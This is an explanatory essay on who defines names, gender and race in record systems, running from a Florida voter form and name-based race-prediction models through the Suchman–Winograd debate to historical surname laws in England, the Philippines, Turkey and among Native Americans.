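# The politics of categories: who defines real names, gender and race in data-driven systems

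## How a person becomes an entry in a classification system

Nearly every record that governments, companies and researchers keep about people sorts them into categories. A tax office needs to know whether someone is married, and a school needs to know which year a child belongs in. Most of this sorting causes no argument, but the sorting of names, gender and race is often disputed, partly because people care how others describe them and partly because pensions, identity documents, online accounts and legal protections can depend on the answer. The disputes include Facebook's rules on which names count as real, the race questions on national censuses, and software that labels faces male or female.

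A category is a heading under which people or things count as the same for some purpose, such as "widow", "under eighteen" or "resident of Leon County". A classification system is a set of categories and the rules for placing people or things in them. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, call it a "set of boxes" into which things go so that some kind of work can follow. Ideally, they write, such a system would sort by one consistent principle, have no overlapping categories, and have a place for everything. They studied disease codes, nursing records and racial classification under apartheid, found no working system that met these requirements, and doubted that any could.

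In a database, a classification system becomes a schema, which is the set of fields and the values each field accepts. A standard is a set of rules that several organisations agree on and follow over time so that their work is compatible. When all 67 Florida counties use the same list of eight race codes, the list is a standard as well as a classification.

A residual category, such as "other" or "unknown", holds the people a classification scheme did not provide for. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, lists forms it takes in surveys, including "not stated", "don't know", "none of the above" and "incoherent", and points out that one such value can cover many different people. Someone may refuse a question because she is afraid, dislikes surveys, or did not understand it. In Florida's state file, for example, race code 9 means "Unknown", while Leon County's *Voter Data Guide* defines the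 same code as "Left Blank". People are often put in a residual category because their group is small. Star cites the Australian and New Zealand list of occupations, which gives a job no code of its own if too few people do it, and observes that prime minister would be one of those jobs.

### One invented record

Suryani, an invented person, has a Javanese mother and a Black American father. Her parents followed the custom of her mother's family and gave her one name, with no surname. She has to fill in a form with boxes for first name, last name, male or female, and one race.

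The form is also invented, but it closely resembles the Florida Division of Elections' *Florida Voter Registration Application Instructions and Form* (2024). That application offers F and M for gender. For race, the applicant must "choose one" of American Indian, Asian/Pacific Islander, Black, Hispanic, White, Multi-Racial and Other. Officials will not process an application unless the applicant completes the row for last and first names, but the race and gender boxes can stay empty. Florida's statute *Uniform statewide voter registration application* requires the form to collect a last, first and middle name and the race or ethnicity that "best describes" the applicant.

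The gender box gives Suryani no trouble. Race is harder, since four of the seven answers are defensible, and she ticks Black. For the name she has one word and two boxes that she may not leave empty, so she types it twice. Using the codes in the Florida Division of Elections' *Voter Extract File Layout* (2025), her record would look like this:

| Field | What she would say if asked freely | Stored value |
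|---|---|---|
| Last name | She has none | Suryani |
| First name | Suryani is her whole name | Suryani |
| Gender | Woman | F |
| Race | Javanese and Black | 3 |

Nothing in the record marks the last name as filler, so anyone who opens the file takes it for her surname. They also see her race recorded only as Black. The loss would have been about as bad if she had ticked "Other". The paper form has a blank line with that option for the applicant's own words, but the extract file stores race as a single character and has no field for the words.

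Florida then copies its voter records into plain text files, which it publishes every month. Most of the information in them is public. In *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name*, Sood and Laohaprapanon (2018) used the 2017 records, which cover nearly 13 million voters, to build a program that guesses a person's race from the spelling of their name.

*A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (Ciston, 2025) defines an instance as one row of a dataset, a feature as an attribute under analysis, and a label as the answer attached to a row for the model to practise on. Suryani's row is now an instance, her name is the feature, and the box she ticked is the label. Sood and Laohaprapanon cut each name into overlapping pairs of letters, so hers would enter as Su, ur, ry, ya, an, ni, and then the same six again. In training, a program adjusts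 the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The model can then give a race for names that were not in its training data. People share the finished model without that data, and the teaching module Teaching Data Fluencies' *Classify* points out that the dataset drops out of sight once someone packages the model. A user of the model has no way to learn that one of the surnames labelled Black was a woman's only name, typed twice.

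If Suryani had ticked "Multi-Racial", none of this would have happened to her. Sood and Laohaprapanon removed multi-racial and Native American voters before training because they had very little data on them. This is defensible as a statistical decision, but it would have excluded her from the dataset for giving the answer closest to how she would describe herself.

### Four ways to assign a category

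Suryani's label came from her own hand, which is only one of the ways in which a person gets a category.

Self-identification means that a person's category is the one she states. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) draw on the sociologist Wendy Roth to distinguish two versions of it. One is the answer to an open question, where Suryani would say "Javanese and Black". The other is the box a person ticks on a form whose options someone else chose, where she was Black. Researchers who call voter records "self-reported" mean the second. Self-identification can also change over a person's life. Hanna and colleagues cite work in which it shifted with people's arrest records and class position.

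An official document can also settle a person's category, because one institution has written it down and others accept the paper. For example, the hospital where Suryani was born might have recorded her as Asian, after her mother, and her later medical files might repeat it. Official papers can also contradict one another. In *Who Do They Think You Are?*, Rahman describes the Rohingya, a minority from Myanmar, many of whom fled to Bangladesh. No official document called them Rohingya. Some of their papers from Myanmar gave their origin as Bangladesh, while the cards they received in Bangladesh gave it as Myanmar.

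Ascription means that another person assigns the category, usually from appearance or name. One interviewer might glance at Suryani and write "Hispanic", while another might choose a different category. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021), a study of racial categories in face datasets, cites research showing that observers' own racial identity affects how they classify others, and that observers agree more about lighter-skinned people than about darker-skinned ones.

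In inference, a statistical model predicts the category from other data. The usual American method for race, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, works from a surname and an address. It multiplies the racial shares among people with that surname by the racial shares in the person's neighbourhood, divides by the national shares and rescales the results to add up to one. The Census Bureau publishes surname shares only for names that at least 100 people have, which leaves out about a tenth of the population. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) explains that for someone with an unlisted name, the standard software uses the national shares in place of the surname shares. Dividing by the national shares then cancels them out, so the prediction depends only on the neighbourhood. If Suryani's surname is unlisted and she lives in an area that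 is 70 per cent white, the method gives her a 70 per cent probability of being white, and an analyst who wants one category per person will record her as white.

The same woman could be recorded as Black on a form, Asian in a hospital's files, Hispanic by an interviewer and White in an analyst's spreadsheet, without anyone breaking a rule. This example is contrived so that all four differ, but smaller disagreements are common. Hanna and colleagues report health studies in which people's own answers differ from their medical records, interviewers' classifications and death certificates.

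A column headed "race" seldom shows how its entries were determined. One of the best-known arguments about algorithmic fairness concerns COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the evidence came from the records of Broward County, Florida. When Hanna and colleagues asked one of the ProPublica journalists who had analysed those records how the county determined defendants' race, he did not know. Sometimes researchers deliberately combine methods. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) used self-reported race where the voter file had it and otherwise inferred race from a separate ethnicity field, so a voter listed as Irish was classified as White.

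### The wrong box and the wrong boxes

People who object to how a system has classified them may be making one of two complaints, which have different remedies. Rahman offers a clear case of each.

The pension system treated Khetrabasi Pradhan, an eighty-year-old man in India, as ineligible because his voter card gave the wrong age. He died, and Indian reporters counted his death among a series linked to hunger. Nobody in this case disputes that pensions should depend on age or that eighty is old enough. The scheme misclassified him, and a correct date on his card would have fixed the error.

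In November 2018, Rohingya refugees at Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh went on strike over new identity cards that described them as "Forcibly Displaced Myanmar National". The description was accurate on the card's own terms, since soldiers had driven them out of Myanmar. But Myanmar's government had refused for decades to use the word "Rohingya", and had left them off its list of national races in 1982. The strikers wanted the word on the card. They objected to the categories themselves, so checking the entries more carefully would not have satisfied them.

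A fair test is whether the complaint would remain if the clerk had made no mistakes. If someone had mistyped Suryani's race code, a phone call would fix it. She could also have it changed from Black to Multi-Racial, though she would then share a code with people whose parents have nothing in common with hers. But she can't have the surname removed, because the schema requires every person to have one.

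Accuracy is relevant only to the first kind of complaint, because researchers measure it by counting how often a classifier's outputs match reference labels, and those labels are themselves values from the scheme. Dasanaike and Imai call the race in the voter files "ground truth". A model that matched every label in the Florida file would be scored as perfectly accurate, and it would return "Black" for Suryani, the same label as on the form. The score also leaves out anyone the model's makers removed beforehand.

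Within those limits, better methods make estimates meaningfully more accurate. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) found that assigning each Florida voter the single most likely race overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead cut these errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points. Dasanaike and Imai trained a model on the full names of two million voters in four Southern states. For North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, it cut the average error in a neighbourhood's estimated Hispanic share from 12.2 points to 3.0, but the error for "Other" fell only from 3.8 to 3.4. The model still uses six categories, none of which is specifically for people of two races.

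The people who build these tools have a serious defence. Many records omit race because the law forbids collecting it or because people prefer not to give it, and without an estimate nobody can check whether lenders or hospitals treat groups differently. Crude categories may be enough for that purpose, since a regulator comparing loan approvals does not need to know that Suryani is Javanese. Hanna and colleagues sharply criticise how the field handles race, but they agree that it would be a mistake to stop measuring it. Bowker and Star also give objectors a reason for caution. If no working system is complete, a scheme cannot be condemned just for leaving someone out, and a critic has to show what harm the omission does and to whom.

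Adding categories helps some of the people left out. Chasalow and colleagues designed their method partly for groups missing from the census tables, and they tested it on religious sects in Lebanon and on Chinese and Japanese residents in the American census of 1900. Instead of official tables, the method uses a list of typical names for each group, which an expert or a language model can write, though somebody still has to decide which groups get a list.

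## Whether categories have politics

Whoever decides which groups get a list of names also decides which groups an analyst can count. Many social scientists call decisions like this political, even when a programmer or a clerk with no interest in politics makes them. No single author puts the argument in exactly this form, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who draws up a classification system keeps some distinctions and drops others.
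2. Someone chooses which ones to keep, and could have chosen differently.
3. The people in the system then have to act through it.
4. So choosing the system is an exercise of power over them.

Bowker and Star write that each category favours one point of view and silences another, and that nobody can avoid this. Hardly anyone disputes that first step in the argument. Star had seen an example in an earlier study, with Gerson, of how a health insurer coded medical procedures. Doctors wanted very specific codes so they could bill for each procedure separately. Data-entry staff and hospital administrators wanted fewer, broader codes, which were less work. Any codebook the insurer printed would suit one side better, and outsiders who saw only the codebook would not know about the disagreement.

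The other steps are more contentious. A well-known argument about them began in 1993, over a program for sending messages around an office.

### Tagging messages in The Coordinator

The Coordinator was a commercial program that grew out of the work of Fernando Flores and the Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd. Winograd (1987) describes their approach as treating language as the main dimension of cooperation between people. They relied on speech act theory, which holds that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I'll send it on Friday", for example, has made a promise and is now obliged to keep it. The philosopher J. L. Austin began the theory, and John Searle later classified speech acts into types.

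Winograd and Flores did not think a computer could work out from a message what its sender was doing, so their program had the sender specify it. The sender chose the type of act from a short menu, which included requests and promises, then typed the message and entered how it related in time to earlier and later ones. The program could then track each exchange on a fixed diagram, where circles stood for the possible states of a conversation and lines for the acts that moved it between them, and warn people when something was about to go wrong. People who label photographs for machine-learning datasets work from a similar kind of menu.

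A clerk who writes to a colleague that the quarterly figures look odd may be asking him to check them, warning him, or just grumbling, and she may not know which until he answers. In The Coordinator she would have to choose one by tagging her message. The designers believed that people at work mostly do not notice what they are committing themselves to, and that choosing a tag would help by making them more aware of it. They also reported that people on large software projects credited the program with big gains in productivity.

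Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, instead saw "an agenda of discipline and control" in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993). Her complaint was partly about language. Researchers who record real conversations find that a speaker's meaning often takes shape in the listener's response, so a tag settles in advance something that people normally leave open. The political part came from the sociologist Harvey Sacks and the philosopher Michel Foucault.

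In a 1966 lecture, Sacks discussed a transcript in which teenagers talk about how likely the police are to stop them, depending on what they drive and how they dress. The teenagers had elaborate typologies of cars, which they used to judge other drivers, and Sacks asked why they bothered when there were already words for these things. He answered that "teenager" is an adult's category, and adults decide what teenagers are like. "Hotrodder" belonged to the kids, who decided who counted as one and what it took, and could punish anyone who fell short. Sacks called it a revolutionary category. Suchman concluded that people use categories to keep others in order, and that refusing a category or adopting a rival one is a form of resistance. She then put Sacks's question to the computer scientists, asking what was wrong with the elaborate ways office workers already had of describing and judging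 what their colleagues said.

Suchman took the example of the soldier from Foucault's *Discipline and Punish*. On Foucault's account, people in the seventeenth century thought of a soldier as an honourable man whose bearing showed his character. By the eighteenth century, armies were producing soldiers by drill. Foucault calls such methods disciplines, because they let one person decide how another's body will move, with what technique and at what speed. Suchman thought The Coordinator disciplined talk in the way drill had disciplined movement. The program also kept a record, which people could later use to call one another to account.

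Flores and his colleagues wrote that the program worked best where users felt confident about their position and knew what others expected of them. Suchman concluded from this that it was a tool for reproducing the existing order, but a tool can depend on settled roles without doing much to keep them settled. She also had not studied anyone using the program, and the field reports she cites found that users, unlike drilled soldiers, took up some parts and ignored others. Her most durable point concerns Flores's claim that "we" could design the coming changes in office work as an improvement. She asked who "we" were, and for whom it would be an improvement.

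### Winograd's reply

Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, answered with a story about his grandfather, who started a small business early in the twentieth century. The grandfather paid for purchases out of his pocket and put the money from sales back in it. This worked well enough with an employee or two, though he became a little more cautious about other people putting money in their pockets. As the business grew, he had to keep proper books, because he needed to know how much had come in and for what, and the tax authorities wanted more than his memory.

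All of Suchman's objections to The Coordinator also apply to bookkeeping. A bookkeeper has to fit each transaction into a standard type, cannot improvise, and leaves a record that others can use to hold people to account. But if every firm or clerk kept accounts in their own way, nobody could match one set of books against another or complete a deal. People who meet every day can ask what a vague remark meant, but people in an organisation with 10,000 employees and thousands of suppliers around the world often can't, so they need categories that everyone understands in the same way. Winograd thinks such categories allow whole kinds of cooperation that would not otherwise exist. The question for him is "not whether to impose standardized regimes, but how to do so appropriately".

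He also denied that he and Flores had ever offered a complete theory of talk. They claimed only that people can theorise action as language for a practical purpose, and that the test was whether the result was useful. He compared this to Rudolf Laban's dance notation, which did not stop people from describing dances in other ways. Computer scientists make up typologies, he argued, because programs can only work with fully specified types, just as civil engineers have to work with the materials they have.

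Winograd then conceded three points. First, explicit tags suit some work better than others. The technology had done much better at managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. Generally, people saw it as an imposition where their work had been fairly loose, and as a help where it replaced a muddle of paper forms. Second, designers can represent work successfully only if the people who do it take part. Third, it is dangerous to believe that any representation captures what matters to people. That would be like a bookkeeper thinking that no accounting problems are left because spreadsheets make no arithmetic errors.

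This is a strong reply, and the concession about participation gives Suchman much of what she wanted. But Winograd supports participation because designs fail without it. By that reasoning, staff would have no grounds to object if a manager, without consulting anyone, found a set of tags that worked well. The bookkeeping story also leaves out that the records that let strangers cooperate let a distant office watch them, which is close to what the political scientist James Scott means by legibility.

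### Suchman's answer

In 1995 the journal *Computer Supported Cooperative Work* printed twelve commentaries on the exchange, with a response from Suchman. Several commentators thought she was against categories, or against managers. In *Speech Acts and Voices* (Suchman, 1995), she says she is against neither. She accepts that categories can enable people as well as constrain them, and that one can only find out which by looking at the particular scheme and the people using it. A scheme is not oppressive just because it serves managers. She objects to designers presenting managers' concerns as everyone's, because this hides the concerns of other people in the organisation.

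Winograd had said The Coordinator's goal was effective coordination. Suchman replied that people in an organisation want different things, so there is no single measure of effectiveness. Another commentator, Bill Curtis, thought that people would judge such tools mainly on performance, not politics. Suchman answered that you cannot measure performance until someone has set the objectives, and that setting them is political. She would still want to know whose interests the tags served, even if they worked.

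This also answers the story about the grandfather, although she does not discuss it. A growing business needs books, but not any particular set of books. A ledger with a line for wages and none for unpaid overtime would balance and satisfy the tax authorities. The owner might never notice the omission, though the staff probably would.

Suchman was less sure how to answer D. W. Randall, who doubted that categories have any political force apart from what people do with them. She had mentioned missionaries who banned native names and gave people Christian ones, and Randall asked whether the harm came from the new names or from the ban. She replied "Both", but admitted that she was "deeply undecided" about how far the design of a thing limits what people can do with it. The four-step argument doesn't depend on the answer, because it concerns the person who chooses the categories rather than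 the categories themselves.

Suchman and Winograd disagreed as colleagues. They had worked together for about fifteen years in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, and she called him a role model for thoughtful design.

### Why people accept other people's categories

In Suchman's examples, a manager, a missionary or a parent can insist that others use a category. Most people use most categories without anyone insisting, and the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu tried to explain why. He saw politics as a struggle for the power "to impose the legitimate vision of the social world" (quoted in Wacquant 2005, *Symbolic power and democratic practice*). Symbolic power is the ability to get others to accept your way of classifying people as the proper one, so that they no longer see it as yours.

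*The Social Space and the Genesis of Groups* (Bourdieu, 1985) argues that people learn the categories they see the world through from their own position in it. Someone who grew up poor may look at an expensive school and think "that's not for the likes of us", even if nobody forbids it. This fills a gap in the third step of the argument, since people can act through a scheme because it seems natural to them, not only because somebody requires it.

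Bourdieu also thinks that naming can help to create a group. People may each feel uneasy privately, and when someone publicly names the unease, they can start to act together. Among the Kabyle of Algeria, poets could do this when a crisis left people unsure what was happening, and it gave them the political standing of warlords or ambassadors. Bourdieu points out that the Greek verb behind "category" meant to accuse someone publicly. Law can have similar effects. Bourdieu writes that a legal boundary decrees a sharp break in something continuous, such as age or territory. He notes that a border can also produce the cultural difference it seems to record, because each state's schools shape the language of the people on its side.

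Bourdieu does not think this power can group just anyone with anyone. A sociologist can sort people by income and education into a "class on paper", but its members become a real group only if someone does the political work of uniting them. That work is more likely to succeed when they already live in similar conditions. *What Makes a Social Class?* (Bourdieu 1987) gives the example of the French category of *cadres*, which covers engineers and executives. Luc Boltanski traced the long work that went into making this category, which looks as if it had always existed.

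A sceptic can fairly object that this account is hard to test. If people fight over a category, Bourdieu can call the fight a symbolic struggle, and if they don't, he can say that they have absorbed the category. He gives little idea of how to recognise people who accept a category simply because they find it accurate. Sociologists are not neutral judges here, since, as Wacquant remarks, they compete with politicians, journalists and official experts to give the authoritative description of society.

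Bowker and Star explain acceptance more simply, as a result of routine. They argue that the easier a system is to use, the harder it is to see. They call this process naturalisation. An object or category becomes natural to a community when its members forget that somebody made it, and under what circumstances. Few people who use a light switch think about the work behind it. Similarly, a doctor who learned the international list of diseases as a student would have had no way to guess that it originally had about 200 entries because that was the most that would fit on the large census sheets then in use.

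People can also keep using categories they do not believe in. Psychoanalysts in the United States must use the terms of the American psychiatric manual to describe their patients if they want insurers to pay. Many reject the theory behind the manual, but they now use its terms as shorthand with each other. One patient told Bowker and Star how she and her analyst chose her diagnosis each year. They wanted one that was serious enough for the insurer but would not harm her if it leaked, and they settled on obsessive-compulsive because they thought it would not hurt an academic.

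Bowker and Star seem to give two different answers about who is responsible for classifications. They write that someone, somewhere, has to argue over the details of every classification, and also that "no one is in control of infrastructure". Both can be true because people made each decision at some point, but so many other systems now depend on the results that no one person can change them. A clerk in Leon County did not choose Florida's eight race codes and cannot add a ninth. This complicates the conclusion about power, because the people who exercised it may have retired decades ago, and those who work with the scheme now may dislike it as much as anyone.

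### Political and unjust

Bowker and Star use "political" in a milder sense than an accusation, and describe the choice of a category as "not bad, but dangerous". Calling a scheme political therefore does not settle whether it is fair. In one of their cases, the American immigration service ranked races and classes of people by how desirable it considered them as residents. The quotas that followed favoured affluent northern and western Europeans over Africans and South Americans, which most people would now call unjust.

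The other case is a list of nursing tasks that nurses drew up. Hospitals usually charged for nursing as part of the price of the room, so their records showed little of what nurses did, and one nurse protested, "I am not a bed!" A team at the University of Iowa worked with nurses around the country to define 336 tasks, from helping a patient cough to preparing someone for grief. Drawing up the list was political by any definition, since its makers wanted recognition and a better claim on hospital budgets, but it is hard to see an injustice in it. The list still carried risks for nurses, because once managers can see each task, they can time it or give the tasks that look unskilled to lower-paid staff.

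Concluding that a political category is unjust therefore takes a further premise, and these writers lean towards different ones. Suchman's is about who had a say, while Bowker and Star care more about who gains and who suffers. These concerns can conflict, since managers can impose a scheme that helps everyone and nurses can design one that ends up hurting nurses.

A more awkward objection is that if every scheme is political, calling one political tells us nothing about it. Traffic lights would count as political because blind people cannot use them. The best answer is that schemes vary greatly in how much power they involve, and one can often judge this by how hard it is to refuse them. Some users of The Coordinator ignored parts of it, apparently without much trouble. Suryani could leave the race box on her form empty but not the surname box. In South Africa under apartheid, a person could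 not opt out of having a race.

Refusal affects how much power there is, but the dispute is mostly about the second premise, that someone could have chosen differently. Winograd's defence makes the categories look like something that growth forces on an organisation, and naturalisation makes them look as if nobody chose them. He is right that large organisations need shared categories, but it takes a separate argument to show that they need the ones they have. Florida's officials, for instance, must have some way to tell voters apart, but a number would do that for Suryani at least as well as a surname she does not have.

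## Legibility and the making of surnames

Governments used surnames to identify people for centuries before they issued identity numbers. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James Scott argues that permanent family names were almost always a state project, because officials needed to identify people they had never met. He calls their goal legibility, meaning how easily a distant authority can identify, count and act on people through records.

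Scott came to the idea of legibility by asking why states so often tried to settle nomads, vagrants, runaway slaves and other people who moved around. He concluded that a settled population was easier to tax, conscript and keep from rebelling. Early states knew very little about who their subjects were or what they owned. To find out, officials had to agree on a unit or a code, use it to classify each person or field, and add up the results. The total could be something nobody had known before, such as the number of men between eighteen and thirty-five in a province. Scott compares such records to abridged maps because they show only what interests the official who ordered them. Records can also change what they describe. For example, where courts recognise only registered owners, people with other claims to the land have to register them or lose them.

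Legibility differs from surveillance, which means watching what particular people do and can be done without records, as when a policeman follows a stranger through a market. A statistics office can know how many widows live in each district without watching any of them. Records make surveillance easier, but they also make mass vaccination easier, and Scott credits a network of reporting hospitals in the United States with the discovery of Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. His darkest example is a map that Amsterdam's statistics office made in May 1941, under Nazi occupation, with one dot for every ten Jews. The map helped to guide the round-ups, and the occupiers eventually deported 65,000 people. Scott says the records only increased what the authorities could do, and that a government could in principle have used them to feed the same people. That is true of the names and addresses, but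 a government that wanted to feed people would more likely have mapped where people were hungry than where Jews lived.

A record can also be legible without being accurate. Suryani's surname is false, but anyone can search for it in the Florida file. Scott, citing the historian Theodore Porter, notes that officials have good reason to prefer a measure that any clerk can repeat over a more accurate one that others cannot reproduce. He adds that an error in a document can have more power, and for longer, than an unrecorded truth. For example, Khetrabasi Pradhan lost his pension because his voter card gave the wrong age.

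### Names that only neighbours can use

In many societies a person has several names. Scott describes people who change names as they pass from infancy to adulthood, and who have other names for joking, for mourning, or for use by their in-laws. Such a person could only answer the question "What is your name?" with "It depends." Villagers find this clear, because each name indicates something about its bearer and the occasion. But a tax collector from outside cannot tell whether three names belong to three men or one, and the villagers may not want to help him.

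The problem in medieval England was that too many men shared the same few names. Scott asks the reader to imagine a tax collector in a district where nine men in ten are called John, William, Thomas, Robert, Richard or Henry. People took a second name when they needed one, based on a man's trade, his father or where he lived, but his children usually didn't inherit it. William Robertson's son might be Thomas Williamson, whose own son would be Henry Thompson, so nothing in the grandson's name pointed to his grandfather. If a man offered no second name, the clerk made one up. Scott thinks many of the people on the fourteenth-century tax rolls never knew what the clerk had called them.

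These inventions became real names partly because people found uses for them. Someone who owed the tax wanted the clerk to identify him correctly so that he would not pay twice. Once eldest sons could inherit the right to manorial land, a father's surname helped them prove their claim. Scott supposes that for a long time many people had both a local name and an official one, and that the official name prevailed as they dealt more often with courts and landlords.

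Scott's evidence that states drove the adoption of surnames is mostly about where and when they appeared. China's Qin state began to impose them around the fourth century BC, along with registration for tax and forced labour. In Tuscany, a census of 1427 recorded a second name for a third of households in Florence, a fifth in smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. The remotest areas did not have settled surnames until the seventeenth century. This pattern fits his argument, but some of it could have arisen without officials, because people in cities meet more strangers and also need to distinguish between those who share a first name.

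### The Philippine catalogue of 1849

Spain tried to establish hereditary surnames in the Philippines in a couple of years, a change that had taken centuries in England. In November 1849 Narciso Clavería, the governor general, ordered families without an inherited surname to take one. *Franciscan Responses to Claveria's Decree on Apellidos* (Cruikshank, 2021) reproduces his decree in translation. In it, Clavería complained that Filipinos adopted saints' names as they pleased. Thousands of people had the same name, while parents and children often had different ones. He said this confused the courts and the tax offices, and made it hard to tell whether a couple were too closely related to marry.

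Clavería's remedy was a catalogue of 60,662 surnames. It included Spanish names, indigenous names that the religious orders had collected, and words for plants, minerals and places. Provincial governors were to send all or part of the catalogue to each parish priest, who would see that every family took a name from it. According to Scott, teachers were to forbid their pupils to use any other surname, and priests and officials were to reject any document that did not carry the new one. Clavería expected the scheme to cost about 20,000 pesos and to bring in at least 100,000 a year in extra revenue.

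Cruikshank points out that officials could not follow a family from one generation to the next because grandparents, parents and children in a single house could all have different surnames, and that the complaint about thousands of people with one name was therefore misleading. For the officials' purposes, a surname taken from a saint would have worked as well as one taken from a tree, as long as children inherited it.

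In 1850 Victorino del Moral, the Franciscan priest of Majayjay, wrote a long letter opposing the plan. He had about 14,000 parishioners, spread over a town and 61 outlying settlements, and could not keep even the existing roll accurate. A man who lived there today, he wrote, might be in Manila tomorrow. He also thought that naming Christians after trees and animals would make them resemble pagans. Above all, he feared violence. Nine years earlier Spanish troops had crushed a religious brotherhood that had held meetings in Majayjay, and families there were still grieving. Other Franciscans in the province joined him in a separate protest, mainly about their own standing. The government had threatened to send an inspector at the priests' expense, and they refused to be treated as civil servants.

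Cruikshank takes the fear of unrest seriously but thinks the argument about standing was weak, since Franciscans had compiled the tax roll for generations from attendance at confession before Easter. The colonial government could not read its subjects' names itself and had relied on these priests to do so.

How fully officials carried out the decree is less certain than the usual account suggests. Scott writes that each town received some pages of the alphabetical catalogue, so whole towns ended up with surnames beginning with the same letter. Cruikshank found little direct evidence of how officials applied the decree. The best comes from the parish of Tigaon, whose 1851 roll lists old and new surnames together. The historian Norman Owen, who studied that roll, concluded that officials assigned names alphabetically in Albay province, but that names in Tigaon and most of the country came from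 all over the catalogue. A column in the Philippine Daily Inquirer, *A sense of order*, reports that many surnames begin with G in Guimbal and with M in Miag-ao, both outside Albay. The alphabetical pattern was therefore probably real in some places, but Scott generalised it too far.

His account of the scheme's main flaw is better supported. The decree required the new registers to include people's previous names, but most left them out. Tigaon's was an exception. Elsewhere officials could follow a family from then on, but they had great difficulty tracing its property and tax payments from before the change.

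### Turkey's surname law of 1934

Most Muslims in Turkey had no fixed family name before the republic required one. The Constitutional Court of Türkiye summarises the law of 21 June 1934 as requiring every Turk to have a surname and to use it after the first name in speech, writing and signatures. The surname may not refer to a rank, a tribe, or a foreign race or ethnicity, or be offensive or ridiculous. According to the encyclopaedia article *Surname Law (Turkey)*, the husband chose the name as head of the household, and his wife could choose it only if he was absent, dead or mentally incapable. Some families picked their own names, officials assigned names to others who were not present, and at least one family bought its name.

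Scott would predict the first two rules, but the third is harder for him to explain, because a tax office can use a Kurdish or Circassian surname as easily as a Turkish one. In 2007 a woman of Circassian descent asked a court in Ankara to change her surname from Kılınçarslan to Çetao, the name her family was known by. Records of her case at the European Court of Human Rights show that the Ankara court refused within a month because Çetao was not Turkish. The regional news site Medya News reports in *Lasting effects of controversial Turkish Surname Law on Kurdish identity* that officials could strike out a forbidden surname without a court order, and that Kurds could not take names in their own language.

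Scott's partial answer is that modern states also try to make their populations more alike, by imposing a common language, a common law and common naming rules. But making everyone a Turk is a different aim from knowing who people are, and can get in the way of it. In *Aktaş and Aslaniskender v. Turkey* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a Turkish citizen of Assyrian origin who had also become Swiss, under the Assyrian surname Amno. Turkey refused to let him use that name, so the two governments had different surnames for the same man, which is the sort of confusion surnames are supposed to prevent. The court held that refusing a new surname only because it was not Turkish violated the right to private and family life.

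Turkey's Constitutional Court had reached the opposite conclusion in March 2011, when it upheld the ban on foreign surnames. *Turkey's Syriacs demanding right to own names* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2011) reports that the case concerned Favlus Ay, a Syriac Christian who wanted to be Paulus Bartuma. According to Akı's *Yabancı Irk ve Millet İsimleriyle Soyadı Alınması Yasağı ve Anayasa Mahkemesi*, the court reasoned that a surname is a strictly personal right, but that parliament may regulate it for public order and the public interest. Akı finds this reasoning faulty, and it is hard to see how a surname like Bartuma would disturb public order. Coptic Solidarity describes a later case in which a court let Assyrian plaintiffs take Assyrian first names but refused them the surname Gabriel because it was Hebrew in origin.

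### Renaming Native Americans

The American government also wanted Native people to have surnames because it was dividing up their land. The General Allotment Act of 1887 allowed the president to break up reservations that tribes held in common and assign plots to individuals. When an owner died, state or territorial law decided who inherited. Many Native people had no family name and could take new names during their lives, so a husband, wife and children might appear on the agency's roll under names with nothing in common, and a court with only the roll could not tell that they were related.

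In 1890 Thomas Morgan, the commissioner of Indian affairs, told his agents to record each family under one surname, warning that heirs could otherwise lose property. He wanted agents to keep Native names that English speakers could pronounce, but clerks often translated names, shortened them or replaced them with English ones. From 1903 Charles Eastman, a Dakota physician, revised the names of the Sioux for the government, grouping relatives under a common surname so that their claims would hold up. Scott returned to the subject in a 2002 article on surnames and the state, written with John Tehranian and Jeremy Mathias. A century after the renaming, Facebook mistook some of the translated names for false ones.

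Morgan and Eastman had a point, because a widow whom the court could not connect to her husband might lose his land. But she needed the court's recognition only because the government had replaced the tribe's ownership with individual titles. A father's surname also suited some peoples badly. The Crow, for example, trace clan membership through the mother, so a child's new surname recorded descent through the wrong parent. Being on the roll did not protect people from losing land under the allotment policy. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, mostly because the government sold land it classed as surplus and owners with full title could sell their plots or lose them for unpaid taxes.

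### Records that keep people apart

Legibility explains why officials in these cases wanted names that were fixed and inherited, why they cared so little about the names people already used, and why the naming so often came with a new tax or a new form of property. It does not explain why a state would record some groups differently from others.

Scott writes mostly about states that impose one system of categories on everybody. Wyrtzen (2017), in *Colonial Legitimization-Legibility Linkages and the Politics of Identity in Algeria and Morocco*, objects that empires often used the same powers to divide people. France ruled Algeria as a colony and Morocco as a protectorate, and he argues that these different legal justifications affected whom officials named and counted, and how. The divisions they recorded gained lasting political importance, and as a result Algerians and Moroccans came to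 make different kinds of claims.

Wyrtzen's objection corrects Scott's emphasis more than his mechanism. An official who wants to treat two groups differently still needs a standard form with a box for the group, and Scott's map of Amsterdam shows a state using uniform records to pick people out. But Wyrtzen is right that legibility cannot explain which boxes the form will have, because that depends on what the rulers are trying to do and how they justify it.

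### People who want to be on the list

The sociologist John Torpey objects instead to the picture of the state as something that pushes its way into society. In *Coming and Going*, he argues that states "embrace" their citizens, using passports, internal passes and identity cards to establish who belongs to them and who does not. This embrace is also a form of control, and Torpey's larger subject is how states took for themselves the right to decide who may travel. But the word allows that people outside the embrace may want to be included, which Scott's account of tax collectors tends to obscure. The Rohingya strikers, for example, wanted identity cards, as long as the cards named them properly.

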